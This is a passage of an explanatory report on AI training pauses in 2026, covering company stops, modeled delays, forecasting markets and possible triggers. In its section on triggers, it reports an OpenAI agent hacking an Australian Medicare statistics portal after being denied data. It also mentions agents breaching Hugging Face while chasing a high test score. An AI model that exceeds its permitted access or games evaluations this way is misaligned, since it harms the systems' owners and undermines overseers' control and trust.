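| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Apparently, lower-risk environments | Several weeks; longer for some |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development of a later version | Later version released in November |
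| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Research and development | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Availability of current models | Until misuse classifiers improve |
| Anthropic, from November 30 | Use of each new frontier model to improve future ones | Research with earlier models | 14 days per model |

Outsiders can do little to check the companies' motives. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler lists cynical explanations for the summer's pauses, such as a wish to cut spending or a shortage of computing power. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post raised similar doubts about Anthropic's delay, but one replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using such a public announcement as cover for racing ahead. The delay is also harder to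 dismiss as publicity because the staff transfers are costly.

### Why a six-week stop costs only a few days

Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay slowed AI development by only two to three days, because Anthropic delayed one training run "while not stopping R&D". During such a delay, researchers can keep improving their methods, and the company can use the chips meant for the run for other work.

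For example, suppose a pretraining run that would have taken 12 weeks starts six weeks late. If better methods discovered during the delay reduce the computation it needs by a sixth, the run takes 10 weeks, and the new model arrives four weeks late instead of six. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Lifland's model.

Suppose also that the new model would make AI research 10% faster. During those four weeks, researchers complete 28 days of work at their current speed, instead of the 30.8 they could have completed with the new model. Once the model arrives, they need about 2.5 days to do the missing 2.8 days of work (2.8 ÷ 1.1).

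In the example, the delayed model is one step on the way to dangerous capabilities, and later training runs start on time. If the delayed model were itself the first dangerous one, the stop would delay dangerous capabilities by most of the four weeks. A stop therefore causes a longer delay when the model it holds back is closer to having those capabilities.

Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even twice the estimate would be less than a week. It covers only the delayed run, though, and moving more than 100 people out of frontier development probably slows Anthropic further.

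In summer 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. This may have delayed the affected models by two weeks, but it probably delayed more advanced AI by less. OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold that summer. That delay is harder to judge without knowing how long the hold lasted or how much better the resulting model would have been.

The 14-day waiting period has a larger modeled effect because it recurs. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid, AI-driven progress, Lifland expects a median delay of about two weeks to full automation of AI research and about four weeks to TED-AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work. TED-AI would come later, so more models would go through the wait first.

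Multiplying the wait by the number of models overestimates the delay, because researchers would keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of Claude remained before humans lost control, and that all progress stopped during each wait. The total delay would then be 84 days (6 × 14), which he still considered hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their result supports Lifland's, but it is not independent evidence, because both depend on the same model.

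These delays are far shorter than what Amodei hopes pacing can achieve. Thirty-seven days is about a tenth of a year, and he argued in his September essay that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The actual effect could be even smaller. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it can end the experiment when it likes. Also, if Anthropic were two weeks ahead of a competitor that did not wait, a four-week delay would postpone the world's first such AI by only two weeks. Amodei calls the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic may well lose part of its lead while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

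### Were the stops coordinated?

None of these stops was a coordinated pause. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer stops probably overlapped, but neither company had to stay paused because the other did. Anthropic described its own actions as pacing within one company, and said that pacing across the field would require coordination between government and industry. Nolan described Anthropic as the second leading laboratory to disclose a training pause, which suggests that Google DeepMind had not announced one by early September.

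OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own incidents, and OpenAI shared details that Anthropic used in its simulations. Both companies then faced a similar problem at about the same time, which is enough to explain why their stops overlapped.

Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter with the stops. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Pacing the frontier success story?" Both companies had endorsed the letter within hours, and OpenAI used the word "pacing" for its own stop. But the signatories had asked for government support, and OpenAI's safety policy already called for a pause at the level Astra seemed to have reached. The letter may have made the stops easier to announce, but the breach and the test results explain them better.

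Amodei hopes that restraint will spread without an agreement. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice, and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to copy it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If that effect is strong, the pressure Anthropic puts on everyone else could outweigh a few weeks of delay in its own work.

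OpenAI's Pachocki proposed coordinating more directly, through common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, which falls as pretraining improves. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a simple version would help but would work less well than other kinds of pacing. It would not account for advances outside pretraining, a weakness Pachocki acknowledged. As of early December, the limits were only a proposal.

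### How 2026 compares with 2023

Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter, but he and several chief scientists signed the one in 2026. Its request was much weaker, since the signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow AI development but set no date for using them.

Companies did more in 2026, when two leading developers gave up some training time and said publicly that safety was the reason. But the longest stop with a stated length, Anthropic's six weeks, is less than a quarter of the six months that the 2023 signatories wanted, and it covers only one stage of the company's training.

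Promises to pause were a poor guide to which companies would stop training. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models became more powerful than it could control, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Six months later, it paused some training anyway.

Several of the 2026 stops had a stated condition for ending, unlike the pause proposed in 2023. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, and Anthropic's pause in releases lasts until its misuse classifiers improve. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. But each company decides for itself when it has met the standard, and Axios' *OpenAI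 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that there was no assurance either company would take enough time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down".

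## What odds have forecasters and prediction markets given?

Until the summer of 2026, most forecasts gave a chance of 13% or less that a leading developer would pause training for safety reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic then both paused training for that reason. Odds on an international halt range from about 5% to 23%, depending on the terms and the deadline. In December 2026, a panel of expert forecasters gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would delay TED-AI by a year or more.

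None of these figures is the probability of a coordinated pause. One company acting alone could resolve most of the questions about developers, while the questions about treaties depend on several governments. Forecasters have paid little attention to the case in between, a binding agreement among American developers.

### Odds on one company stopping

Early forecasting questions covered only pauses made for narrow reasons. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked Metaculus users, who compete for accuracy instead of money, whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three.

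Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) would resolve yes only if at least one of the three companies announced, before 2026, a pause in all training runs above a certain size and gave safety as the reason. Metaculus users put the chance at 5% in October 2024, 2.5% by mid-2025, and 0.1% late that year.

Much of that drop came from the approaching deadline. A 5% chance spread evenly over the 15 months from October 2024 is about 0.34% a month, which leaves about 2% with six months to go. Forecasters in mid-2025 therefore considered a pause about as likely in any given month as they had the previous fall. The deadline passed without a known announcement of that kind.

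Kalshi's contract had a much looser condition and a deadline one year later. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026), a page that tracks prediction markets, listed it at 10% on June 3, 2026. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* listed it at 13% a few days later. Both prices are from before OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face became public in July 2026.

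By the fall, traders considered a training pause a real possibility. On October 10, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported a price from Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based prediction market, and described the scenario as "considered fringe just months ago". A 40% chance over three weeks implies about 16% a week for Anthropic alone, more than forty times the weekly chance of about 0.35% that Kalshi's June price implied for any of four companies.

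That jump followed the summer's stops and a broader one at OpenAI. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which carries AI-written summaries of a report in The Verge, dates the OpenAI stop to September 20 and describes it as a halt to all training of the company's top models. Traders may have expected Anthropic to follow, as it had in August. Anthropic announced a training delay on November 30, a month too late for bets on October to pay out.

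Two questions came closer to coordination, though both concerned promises. In mid-2025, Metaculus users gave a 10% chance that three or more frontier developers would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. According to a list of related questions on Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause*, traders in January 2025 gave a 62% chance that OpenAI would announce by 2027 that it was cooperating with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or Google to reduce racing, but only a 16% chance that it would voluntarily pause its capabilities research before 2027.

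### Did the August stops meet Kalshi's terms?

Kalshi's full terms expressly include pauses limited to models above a certain size or "with some other constraint", so a partial stop is enough. Read literally, the terms cover both OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its newest models and Anthropic's pause in its higher-risk training environments.

The pause must also be "for safety reasons", and OpenAI gave that reason publicly. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), published on the Chinese business site Yicai, reports Altman's explanation that the company had stopped some training so that safety, alignment and monitoring could keep up with the models. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) also attributes the safety motive to the company. Some online commenters quoted by 刘 suspected that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse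 for a training run that had gone badly. Kalshi's staff could hardly check whether a company was using it that way, so in practice the condition depends on the company's stated reason.

The remaining condition concerns which sources count. The full terms accept statements from the four companies as well as reporting by *The New York Times*, but the summary shown to traders mentions only the newspaper. Coverage elsewhere, such as the *Time* report *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), would not count under either version. OpenAI's statement of August 18 would count under the full terms, but the summary would also require a suitable article in the *Times*.

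If the full terms govern, the contract should have expired early and paid $1 to everyone who had bet on a pause. Someone who bought at 10 cents in early June would have received ten times the stake in 11 weeks, before fees. It is unclear whether Kalshi paid out on that basis. Its rules let it review an outcome before settling, and a reviewer could argue that most people take "pause" to mean something larger.

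A user called quinz had pointed out the problem months before. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, which preserves a copy of the market page from February 2026, includes quinz's comment that the question was "so weird" because companies "routinely pause development" and delay models over safety concerns. If quinz was right, a literal reading made a yes almost certain, and a price of 10% was far too low. Traders were probably betting on a large, well-publicized pause that Kalshi's staff would accept as a yes.

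The June price is therefore weak evidence that traders misjudged the companies, because one in ten events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 10% will happen. Traders also had some reason to expect no pause, since Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause in February. Mills and Sabin add that the company had said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

OpenAI's August halt would probably not have met Metaculus's stricter wording, because OpenAI announced no stop to pretraining and kept running smaller jobs. The September halt, which covered all training of its most capable models, probably would have, although OpenAI defined it by capability instead of size. Metaculus users were right to expect no qualifying halt before 2026, but the same question with a deadline one year later would probably have resolved yes.

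### Odds on laws and treaties

Forecasters have generally given low odds to government restrictions on training. To resolve yes, Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* required only a commitment by January 2025 to limit training runs above a stated size, including through permits or penalties. The commitment had to be in an executive order, statute or binding regulation. President Biden's 2023 reporting order did not go that far, and the market resolved no. One commenter had put the chance at 15–20%.

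A broader Kalshi market asked whether any federal law regulating AI would be enacted by the end of 2025, and Quiver Quantitative reported its price as 6%. Limits on how companies train models would have counted, so anyone who accepted that price should have put the chance of a law pausing training by then at 6% or less.

The US government could also acquire powers that stop short of a training pause. In Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025), 18 forecasters gave a median probability of 10% to such a veto before 2028. In July 2026, according to Orrery's *The market moved*, Polymarket traders gave a 31% chance that the government would remove public access to "another" Anthropic model that year. Either power would apply to finished models and might not restrict the training of new ones. But a company that could not sell a new model might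 decide that training it was not worth the cost.

In early 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 5% chance that an international pause would be in effect on January 1, 2028. A pause that began in 2026 and ended in 2027 would not count. In March 2026, Manifold traders gave a 23% chance of an enforced moratorium at any time before 2034.

These two prices are compatible, despite the large gap between them. A 23% chance spread evenly from March 2026 to the end of 2033 is about 3.3% a year, or roughly 6% by the start of 2028. This suggests that the higher price mostly reflects the extra six years, and that the traders behind it were no more optimistic about an early agreement. However, the comparison ignores the differences in wording, and the chance is unlikely to be spread evenly. It might rise sharply after a disaster, for example.

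The table orders the questions roughly from the weakest event to the strongest. A dash means that the surviving record gives no figure.

| Event | Source | Deadline | Estimate | Participants or volume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four developers pauses any AI work for safety | ClearMarket; Solflare | Before 2027 | 10%, then 13% (June 2026) | About $5,000 traded | August 2026 stops appear to meet the full terms |
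| One of three developers pauses a model after detecting dangerous capabilities | jleibowich and will_aldred | Before 2025 | – | 52 forecasters | No for all three |
| Anthropic pauses training | 24/7 Wall St. | End of October 2026 | 40% (October 10, 2026) | – | No known announcement by the deadline |
| One of three developers pauses all runs above a certain size | Metaculus | Before 2026 | 5% (October 2024), 2.5% (mid-2025), 0.1% (late 2025) | 82, 85 and 129 forecasters | No known announcement by the deadline |
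| Three or more developers jointly commit to constrain capabilities | Metaculus | Before 2026 | 10% (mid-2025) | – | Deadline passed |
| US government removes access to another Anthropic model | Orrery | End of 2026 | 31% (July 2026) | $10,400 traded | Open |
| Any US law regulating AI | Quiver Quantitative | End of 2025 | 6% (undated) | Volume of 93,613 | Deadline passed |
| US veto over the deployment of frontier AI | Metaculus | Before 2028 | 10% (June 2025) | 18 forecasters | Open |
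| US legal limits on large training runs | Manifold | Before 2025 | – | 80 traders | No |
| International pause on large runs in effect | Manifold | On January 1, 2028 | 5% (early 2025) | – | Open |
| Enforced international moratorium | Manifold | Before 2034 | 23% (March 2026) | 9 traders | Open |

### The Swift Centre panel

The most recent estimates, and the only ones here of how long a delay might last, come from eight forecasters at the Swift Centre. Oscar published the results in December 2026. Each forecaster estimated the chance that pacing mandated by the US government would delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months, and did the same for deliberate pacing of any kind, including voluntary measures. They also wrote down their reasons.

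The panel's pooled chance that pacing of any kind would cause a delay of a year or more was 19%. Oscar interpolated the pooled answers between the four thresholds and got a median delay of about four months and a mean of about eight. The median implies that a delay of at least one month has a chance above 50%, and a delay of at least six months has a chance between 19% and 50%. A delay of two years or more must be less likely than 19%, though the panel disagreed widely about how much less. The mean is about twice the median because a small chance of a very long delay raises the mean.

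The panel thought a one-month delay would be fairly easy, but found a year-long delay much harder to picture without government action. One or two companies might slow down by choice, but a voluntary slowdown would last only if it included a wider group of developers near the frontier. The forecasters thought governments would be more likely to force that group to cooperate after an AI-caused catastrophe.

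Forecasters disagreed about long delays mainly because of China. They differed on how fast Chinese developers would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and on how likely the two countries were to make a deal. A forecaster who expects China to close the gap within months has little reason to expect an American slowdown to last a year, because the pressure to end it would grow as the American lead shrank.

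The panel split evenly on the chance of a mandated delay of at least one month, with four members at 25–30% and four at 55–70%. The lower group tended to expect TED-AI sooner, which could explain most of the split even if all eight agreed on how likely the government was to act in any given year. For example, if the chance of a mandate that causes a month's delay is 20% a year until TED-AI arrives, someone who expects TED-AI in a year and a half would give a 28% chance (1 − 0.8¹·⁵), and someone who expects it in four years would give 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). The 20% is illustrative, but the two results fall within the two groups' ranges.

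Faster progress could instead push a government to act sooner, because it is more alarming. Oscar thinks the extra time matters more, because officials need time to understand the technology and pass strong laws.

The panel's forecasters thought US states were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing but less able to cause a major delay. Federal action needs the president's support or a two-thirds majority in both chambers of Congress. Some kind of legal mandate can therefore be likely even if a long delay is unlikely.

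Oscar suspects the forecasters may have underrated one path to a longer delay, in which a short pause gives public concern and coordination time to grow, and legislators then extend the pause. An eight-person panel asked about separate thresholds could easily miss this link. But a short pause could also use up political support if nothing bad happened during it.

The 19% covers more than coordinated pauses. A series of waiting periods or heavy monitoring could cause a year's delay without training ever stopping. But most forecasters thought a long delay would require the government to bind many developers at once. By the panel's reasoning, the chance of a coordinated pause that delays TED-AI by a year is therefore probably somewhat below 19%. A shorter coordinated pause could be more likely, but the panel gave no separate figure for one.

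### How reliable are these estimates?

Several of the markets had too little trading for their prices to mean much. ClearMarket recorded $4 of trading in Kalshi's contract over 24 hours in early June, and about $5,000 since the contract opened in December 2024. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page shows a total of $27,258, perhaps because it counts each contract at its full $1 value instead of the price paid. Either way, one person could probably have moved the price with a few hundred dollars.

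Manifold prices can be unstable. Its copy of the Metaculus question about large training runs stood at 12% in January 2025, with 57 traders, and at 4% in February, with 59. The Manifold market resolves according to the Metaculus question, where a larger group of forecasters had given 5% in October 2024, less than half of Manifold's January price.

A market's wording can matter more than its number of traders. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, at 25% in May 2026, had only three traders, but more traders would still have had trouble telling which companies count. A company must have a market capitalization above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. OpenAI was private when it announced its August stop and had revenue of $6.7 billion in the three months to June, according to 刘. It would qualify only if the value investors put on a private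 company counts as market capitalization. Anthropic's sales were running at an annual rate above $65 billion by the end of July, but it had not yet earned that much in a full year.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) complains that forecasting sites are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". The charge is harsh, since the people who write such questions rarely know what form an event will take. Kalshi's question writers could not have known in 2024 that the first stops would affect one stage of training for two weeks.

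Long deadlines make a price even less reliable. The moratorium question won't resolve before 2034 unless a treaty comes first, so a trader who thinks 23% is far too high must wait more than seven years for a payout in play money. Hope may also affect the price, as the only comment on the question reads "I hope so...".

The odds also depend on who takes part. Kalshi bars employees of the four companies, and anyone with inside information, from trading the contract. This is sensible, but it excludes the people most likely to know that a company is about to stop a training run. Metaculus takes volunteers. The Swift Centre's eight forecasters were chosen for general forecasting skill. Oscar advises against deferring to them fully, though he notes that such forecasters are usually strong on near-term questions.

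Forecasters who do well on other topics may not do as well on AI. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and automated forecasters have underestimated the speed of its progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found only one clear miss among the benchmarks it reviewed. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low.

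That error matters for pauses because hacking incidents led to the stops of 2026. Forecasters who expect hacking skill to grow slowly will also expect such incidents later, and so give a pause too low a chance. Epoch AI thinks many of these forecasters also overestimated how reluctant developers would be to publish high Cybench scores for fear of scrutiny. Overestimating developers' caution would have the opposite effect, making a pause seem too likely.

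The record on pause questions is too short to show how accurate the forecasts are, and one decision about what counts as a "pause" can change the score from poor to excellent. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the forecasts are 2.5% for a large-run pause before 2026, 10% for Kalshi's contract and 40% for Anthropic in October, and only Kalshi's event happened. The average is (0.0006 + 0.81 + 0.16) ÷ 3, or about 0.32, which is worse than always answering 50%. If Kalshi's staff instead ruled that the summer's stops were too small to count and no larger one qualified, the average would fall to about 0.06.

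The Swift Centre panel's forecast can never be scored in this way, because nobody can observe the delay it predicted. Alexander hopes AI forecasters might eventually answer questions about cause and effect by combining many conditional forecasts, but in a test about a year earlier, AI forecasters did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

Even so, the panel deserves more weight than the older forecasts of government action, mainly because it is newer. Metaculus users estimated the chance of a US veto in June 2025, and the two Manifold prices on international pauses date from early 2025 and March 2026. All three predate the July hacking disclosures, the employees' letter and the first training stops by leading developers. Those events probably raised the chance of government action, so the older forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high as estimates for December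 2026.

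## What could trigger a pause?

A disaster that people can clearly trace to AI is probably the most likely trigger for a long, coordinated pause. In response to the smaller alarms of 2026, companies stopped parts of their own training and the US government held back or withdrew particular models, but no government publicly ordered competing developers to stop training.

A pause could also follow a jump in measured capability, a discovery that threatens national security, heavy job losses, or a decision by one or two leaders without an incident prompting it.

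### A disaster or near-disaster

A disaster would lead to a coordinated pause only if investigators traced the harm to an AI model, officials concluded that rival models carried the same risk, and a government with power over several developers ordered them to stop. As an illustration, if each of these three steps had a 60% chance once the previous one had happened, about 22% of disasters would end in a pause (0.6³).

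OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how much a minor incident does to bring about a pause. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on June 19, Australian time. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

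OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12 but did not tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 after phoning Sam Altman to complain. His deputy, Richard Marles, called it "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and opened an inquiry.

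In November Albanese promised a safety regulator for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that companies would have to keep security controls throughout a model's development and quickly report misaligned behavior, or face fines. The government also accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations. One was to consider making it a crime for companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

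Nothing in the plan would halt a training run. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the inquiry's report from the prime minister's department, even recommends that Australia keep encouraging frontier companies to set up research and training there so that it gains leverage over them.

The breach is weak evidence of what a real disaster would do. Albanese called its direct effects minor, and Australia has no frontier developer to stop. The breach also added to a response that had already begun, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), and the planned laws will not arrive before 2027. The timing still matters for any forecast, because three months passed before the victim learned of the incident, and a law on faster reporting of such incidents may take another year or more.

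Other governments were no faster. In late September, after the summer's incidents, *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) described their response so far as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting".

### A scenario from 2023

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop to forecast how AI policy might unfold by 2030. About 20 forecasters and subject experts took part, but only five or six answered each question on average. The organizers warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning new information could easily change them.

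One group wrote a story in which a disaster leads to a lasting pause. In 2026, a terrorist cell uses a model at the level of GPT-5 to run an automated blackmail campaign. The system hacks email accounts and cameras for compromising material on politicians in five countries, and adds faked audio and video that nobody can distinguish from real recordings. Politicians resign, several kill themselves, and someone is assassinated. After an Interpol team uncovers the campaign, the United States leads the world towards a treaty that bans training runs above roughly 10²⁸ FLOP. China resists at first, then joins because its access to AI chips depends on taking part.

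The group was right that OpenAI would release GPT-5 in 2025, but its assumptions about competition have proved wrong. In the story, China is at least five years behind and has not trained a model as good as GPT-4 by the time of the pause. In reality, Chinese developers are some months behind the frontier and passed GPT-4 long ago. China would therefore give up more by joining a treaty than the story assumes, because it is close enough to have a chance to lead.

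The story also includes only four developers capable of building a model like GPT-5: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the US government. That was doubtful even by the workshop's own forecasts, in which participants gave a 51% or 68% chance, depending on policy towards AI hardware, that more than ten organizations would be at the forefront of transformative AI in 2030.

The treaty also might not have stopped anyone at first. Its threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP is about 22 times the estimated training compute of Grok-3, released in February 2025. If training compute kept growing at its long-run rate of four to five times a year, the largest runs would reach the threshold only in early 2027.

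The scenario is most useful as a list of conditions for a pause: a harm that affected politicians personally, investigators who could attribute it to AI, a handful of developers, a weak rival, and chips that inspectors could track. The real incidents of 2026 met few of these conditions.

### Do warning shots make a pause likely?

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident that changes what governments or companies are willing to do. It could lead to a pause by making the danger seem less abstract than it does today. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points to the large gap between the harm AI has done so far and the harm that advocates of a halt expect, which leads many people to wait for more evidence. A visible disaster would narrow that gap.

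Such incidents also look more likely than they once did. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that early writers on AI safety expected systems to go from apparently safe to catastrophic with little in between, but models have turned out to be uneven, strong at some tasks and weak at others. An uneven model can attempt something harmful and fail. Oscar adds that the situations where AI is most dangerous are also the most likely to produce major warning shots, and therefore major pacing.

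Other technologies offer some support. Regulators paused each of the activities below after an accident or a near miss.

| Event | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lapses at US government laboratories, 2014 | US funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | About three years | Other research on viruses |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | China's approvals of new reactors | About 19 months | Most construction already under way |
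| Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Flights of that model | About 20 months in the United States | Other Boeing and Airbus aircraft |

A pause does not always require a disaster at home. One followed the laboratory lapses of 2014, which killed nobody, and China stopped approving reactors after an accident in another country. After the first 737 MAX crash, which killed 189 people, American regulators told pilots how to handle the suspected fault and let the plane keep flying. They grounded it only after the second crash. All three pauses were narrow. Because a pause followed in every case, these examples cannot show how often such events lead to one.

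An AI incident may be harder to interpret than a plane crash. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that one person's warning shot is another's "easily patched minor bug", and that people who call for a warning shot are really asking for an event that will convince them. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is an example. Redwood found that the agents were trying to get a high test score, which could reassure someone who feared a long-term plot, or alarm someone who had assumed that models stay inside their test environments.

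The same post argues that a disaster becomes a warning shot only for people who already understand what it would mean. Others may barely notice it. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* compares the public to spectators at a racetrack, who see the same blur whether a car is going 150 miles an hour or 400.

Even a very large disaster might do little to raise some experts' estimates of the risk from AI. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which skeptics expected to raise theirs only from 0.10% to 0.25% after incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. But a government could stop training because a model had caused 100,000 deaths, whatever it thought about extinction, so the study is weaker evidence against a pause than it seems.

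Blame may also fall on one company, and regulators might then stop only that developer, just as they did not ground Airbus planes because of a fault in a Boeing. Australia's response is a partial counterexample, since the anger was directed at OpenAI but the proposed standards cover every frontier company.

A narrow fix is usually less disruptive than a pause and easier to defend. After the Medicare breach, officials moved the data. OpenAI responded to the summer's incidents partly with closer monitoring, which let most of its training resume. When fixes like these work, they weaken the case for a general pause.

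An alarm can even make states speed up. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 frightened Americans into spending more on rockets and science. A government hit by an AI-run cyberattack might likewise decide that it needed stronger models for defense. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares a future AI disaster with COVID-19 and predicts that humanity may react minimally or in ways that backfire.

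How much warning shots affect the odds of a pause depends largely on how likely a disaster is before TED-AI arrives. The Swift Centre panel put the overall chance of a delay of a year or more at 19%, but didn't separately estimate the chance of one after a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would make such a delay 60% likely. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10%, catastrophes would account for 6 of the 19 percentage points (0.1 × 0.6), and other triggers for the rest. If it were 25%, catastrophes would account for 15 points.

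### A dangerous capability

A test result can also trigger a pause, provided someone has decided in advance what result is too dangerous. OpenAI's stop in the summer over Astra's hacking ability came close to this, but OpenAI had written the rule and judged the evidence itself, and the rule applied only to OpenAI.

The US government's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos shows that an alarming capability can prompt government action without a disaster. The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's safety efforts, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), but by early May it was working with the leading companies on a new federal response. A week later, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that officials disagreed about safety reviews and had issued no new rules. Trump signed a first order on June 2, and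 R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes the approach as voluntary.

Officials took tougher action within weeks. They gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its newly released Mythos and Fable models, citing an unspecified "national security threat", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

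Both steps applied to finished models, not to training, and still met resistance. One investor told Axios that the AI party "now has a hall monitor", and *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that delays could lower AI companies' valuations. A halt to training would cost their investors more.

The automation of AI research is a stronger candidate than hacking ability, because it worries even people who consider a general freeze unworkable. Koser, an expert, told R&D World that "we're just going to pause this" was not a realistic position, but that a system that can improve itself perhaps should not exist "until we know it's safe". The employees who signed the July 2026 letter also feared the automation of AI research.

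Such a trigger would be hard to act on in time. AI takes over research gradually, so there is no single day when a test result changes from pass to fail, and the companies hold most of the evidence. A developer whose models speed up its research also gains more from each extra week, which gives it more reason to keep going. The US government took roughly two months to go from alarm at Mythos to a first order. If AI had already tripled the speed of research, developers would make what used to be six months of progress in that time.

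### A discovery that threatens national security

In the closest known case of a government asking several rivals to stop work at once, the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told US officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on this work. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked for the pause partly because it feared China could steal the work.

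As VandeHei describes it, the request covered only one line of mathematical research, not the training of models. VandeHei's report gives no length or legal basis for the request, and it is unclear whether every company complied. Some cryptography research still became public. Anthropic released papers on lattice cryptography, a separate branch of the subject, at the end of November.

Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on December 8 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause such research. VandeHei attributes the request to the administration, not specifically to the NSA, so both accounts could be true if another office made the request.

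Other parts of the story are better supported. The NSA said publicly on December 2 that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government.

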